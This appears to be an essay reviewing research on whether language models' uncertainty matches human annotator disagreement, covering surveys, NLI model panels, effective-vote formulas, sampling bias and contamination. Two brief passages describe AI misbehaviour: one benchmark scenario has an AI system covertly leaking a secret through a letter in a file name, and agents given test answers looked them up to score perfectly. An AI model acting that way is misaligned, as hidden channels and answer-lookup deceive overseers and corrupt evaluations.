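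Suppose everyone in one group rates a scenario's plausibility at 50 out of 100, while in a second group half the people rate it 0 and half rate it 100. A model whose probability of "yes" is 0.5 matches the average rating of both groups, but asking the model for ratings can separate them. If testers treat repeated samples as different people, a model that writes "50" every time matches the first group exactly but is at a Wasserstein distance of 50 points from the second.

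People may disagree about an item because each of them is unsure or because they are confident in different answers. To tell which, researchers need to know how sure each person is. *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes 225 premise-hypothesis pairs for which five annotators each gave a label and a confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The paper concludes that people can disagree while being fairly sure of their answers. But someone who is confident that a premise leaves a hypothesis open may still be very unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

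People are also not very good at reporting their own confidence. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) avoids asking for it by having people mark a range on a scale instead of a point. Wide ranges indicate that individuals are unsure, while narrow ranges in different places indicate that they disagree with each other.

Human uncertainty and disagreement can occur separately. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses images of handwritten digits, with "unsure" as an option for annotators. Annotators disagreed about some images even though none of them chose "unsure", and on other images some were unsure but everyone chose the same digit.

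### Whether uncertainty rises where people disagree

A model might be less certain about the items that divide people, even if its uncertainty doesn't mean the same thing as human disagreement. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, using 38 survey questions without correct answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. At least 5,079 people had answered each question, so the human responses had little sampling noise.

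They computed eight measures of uncertainty for Llama and Mistral models and looked for correlations with human answers of at least 0.3. Three measures reached this level in most models:

- the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens
- the probability of each answer
- how much that probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the model

The paper is inconsistent about whether two other measures also did, including the entropy over just the answer letters. The total entropy over all tokens and the two measures based on the model's own evaluation of its answer did not.

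Only the first of the three measures directly tests whether models are more uncertain on questions where people disagree more. Moore and colleagues computed the other two separately for each answer, so those correlations concern which answers are popular, not which questions divide people. The top-ten entropy matched human disagreement less well in larger models, so the result may not hold for today's leading ones. The match may also partly reflect the number of answer options. A question with five options allows more entropy than one with two, for both people and models, and the measure doesn't correct for this.

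A regression on five of the measures predicted human entropy with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions left out of the fitting, and above 0.6 when fitted and tested on all 38 questions. The first figure is more informative, because even five measures unrelated to people's answers would reach a correlation of nearly 0.4 when fitted and tested on the same 38 questions.

Correlations on inference items are weaker. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports a median correlation of 0.235 between model entropy and human uncertainty on text, across 13 models that accept both text and images. Five annotators give only a rough estimate of disagreement, so even a perfect model would have a correlation well below 1. For emotion labeling, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for four language models and 0.47 for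 a small model trained on the task. For images, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports 0.24 to 0.55.

### A panel of nine models

Different models might represent differences between people better than one model does. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having each label 1,000 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI once. The models' votes matched the labels of the 100 human annotators less closely on pairs where the annotators disagreed more. When the pairs were sorted into thirds by human disagreement, the total variation distance between the models' votes and the human label shares was 0.19 in the third with the most agreement, 0.26 in the middle third and 0.35 in the most divided third.

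Some of this increase would occur with human voters too. The last two rows of the table are calculated for typical items, with shares of 80, 15 and 5 percent when people mostly agree and 45, 35 and 20 percent when they are divided.

| Distance from the human shares | People mostly agree | People are divided |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Nine people picked at random | 0.13 | 0.18 |
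| Nine votes for the most common answer | 0.20 | 0.55 |

On divided items, the panel is about twice as far from the human shares as nine people would be, but much closer than a panel that always voted unanimously for the majority answer. So the models' votes spread out somewhat where people disagree. The panel's entropy had a correlation of 0.30 with people's.

Nine models are a poor substitute for nine people because they tend to depart from the majority answer on the same items. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

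$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, ten people drawn from the survey are worth 5.8. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's value to 1.9 votes.

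### Agreement with a person left out

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that models agreed with people much less often on texts that divided human readers, but so did other people. The study took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Its three authors and 13 models answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it contains negative campaigning. For each author in turn, the researchers sorted the texts by whether the other two authors agreed, then compared each model's answers with that author's.

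| | Other two agree: models | Other two agree: people | Other two disagree: models | Other two disagree: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The human figures follow from the paper's reported agreement rates between pairs of authors. The 0.50 is true by definition, because if two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a third always agrees with exactly one of them.

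The fall from 0.89 to 0.66 therefore doesn't show that models handle divided texts worse than people do. When the other two people disagree, the third person's answer is the majority answer of the three, so the models matched the majority on about two thirds of the divided texts. Some of that agreement may come from favoring whichever answer is more common in a study. As with the students and GPT-5.1 in *STRIVE*, a model can agree with individuals about as often as they agree with one another without reproducing the group's distribution of answers.

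### What such a correlation is good for

A modest correlation can help researchers decide which items people should check. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by picking the ten texts in each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, then giving them to 165 crowd workers. The workers disagreed more about the second set, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 0.5.

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they gave the majority human answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when at least one model differed. Sending people only the items on which the models disagreed would therefore miss 29 of the 319 unanimous items, because the models gave an answer to those 29 that most people didn't choose.

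Probabilities can also be useful without being calibrated to people, if researchers combine them with some human answers. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three models state the probability of each category for texts such as news sentences. They used these probabilities to estimate how the categories differed between sources or over time, then corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels. Using the probabilities instead of only the most likely category reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3 to 21 percent with the simpler of two correction methods.

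Matching human disagreement does not show that a model represents why people disagree. A model can match the entropy of people's answers while favoring the wrong ones, and even identical shares of answers can come from different reasons. When *In the Eye of the Beholder* replaced captions with the photographs they describe, annotators kept their label but gave a new reason for it in 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations that the researchers compared.

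How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. For one of the political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions, and their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what the question meant. A model trained to match the original split would have learned a distribution that better instructions would change.

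### Whose disagreement

The share of people who say "yes" also depends on whom researchers ask. Suppose a survey asks 80 people from one group, 90 percent of whom say "yes", and 20 from another, 30 percent of whom do. The survey's overall share is 78 percent, but if the two groups are equally large in the population, the population's share is 60 percent. A model perfectly calibrated to the survey would be 18 points too high for the population and 48 points too high for the second group. Surveying more people in the same proportions would reduce the sampling noise but not this error.

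Using the share of people who chose each answer as the target assumes a single human distribution. Baan and colleagues list this assumption as one of the method's weaknesses, because an average across groups may represent none of them. They add that researchers in natural language processing usually don't control for annotators' backgrounds, incentives or expertise.

These experiments often sample narrow groups of people. Nearly all of the people who judged the everyday statements lived in the United States, and the likelihood ratings in ProbCOPA come from native English speakers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* used 21 annotators, most of them non-native speakers and three of whom also wrote the paper. The human coders in the political science study were three doctoral students at Harvard. A close match with any of these groups is evidence about that group, and researchers would need new surveys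 to test whether it holds for others.

### Tests with known chances

If a probability is supposed to describe an event, the best test is one where the true chance is known. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, make this possible with three simulated worlds, about peer review, loan defaults and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, but the model reads a memo that leaves some of them out. The true chance, given the memo, is

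$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{memo})=\frac{\text{total probability of the states that fit the memo and lead to "yes"}}{\text{total probability of the states that fit the memo}}$$

In one case, the secret is a letter from a to h. Half of the time, the system leaks it by writing it at a particular position in a file name. Otherwise the letter there is random. The letter turns out to be h. If the system leaked the secret, the chance of an h is 1 in 8, and if it didn't, the chance is 1 in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

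$$\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/26}=0.765$$

The model doesn't know the rule and has to infer it from other memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with 25 such examples each. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true chances in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true chances rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50. If the true chance is 50 percent, those divergences correspond to answers of about 79 and 87 percent.

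ChaosNLI provides no such reference. Its shares are estimates from a limited number of people and depend on how the researchers asked the question. Even a larger survey would not turn them into chances. Suppose 100 people correctly work out that the chance of a leak is 0.765, and each has to say whether the system leaked the secret. All 100 should say "yes", because that is the more likely answer. The share answering "yes" is then 1.00, although the chance of a leak is 0.765.

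A model can do well on ProbabilityBench and still fail to match the share of people who choose each answer in a survey, or the reverse. ProbabilityBench tests whether a model can estimate a probability from examples and report it, which doesn't require knowing how people answer. A model that matches the survey shares can predict people's answers, including their errors.

Failures on the two kinds of test may be more closely related, because a model that rarely reports a probability near one half will do badly on both whenever the right number is in the middle. Testing the ProbCOPA models on known chances would help show whether their lack of middle ratings is general. It would not show whether their ratings of everyday events are too extreme, because the simulated rules are invented.

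### Whether models had already seen the answers

A model may also match a survey because its training data included the results. The Pew surveys that Moore and colleagues used ran from August 2022 to August 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1, one of the models they tested, in July 2024. The ChaosNLI labels have been public since 2020. Kohli writes that he uses the standard terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" in his prompt because models have learned from inference benchmarks that use them.

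Exposure could make a model look better or worse at predicting disagreement than it is. A model that had memorized the shares would match people on those items but not necessarily on new ones. One that had memorized only each pair's official label would tend to be too certain. Kohli's panel chose the majority human answer on only 72 percent of the MNLI pairs, so the models weren't simply reproducing the ChaosNLI results, although some may have memorized older labels.

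New data reduce the problem to different degrees. *In the Eye of the Beholder* collected new answers, but to pairs that have been public since 2015. Dai and colleagues can generate new cases as needed. They also let AI agents see the test answers while writing a prediction program. Many of the programs got every answer right by looking it up, but their decisions were still worse than the best possible ones when scored against the true probabilities.

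No such reference exists for surveys. The closest equivalent would be to put old and new items in one survey after a model's release and check whether the model matches people better on the old ones. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Kohli reports such a comparison.
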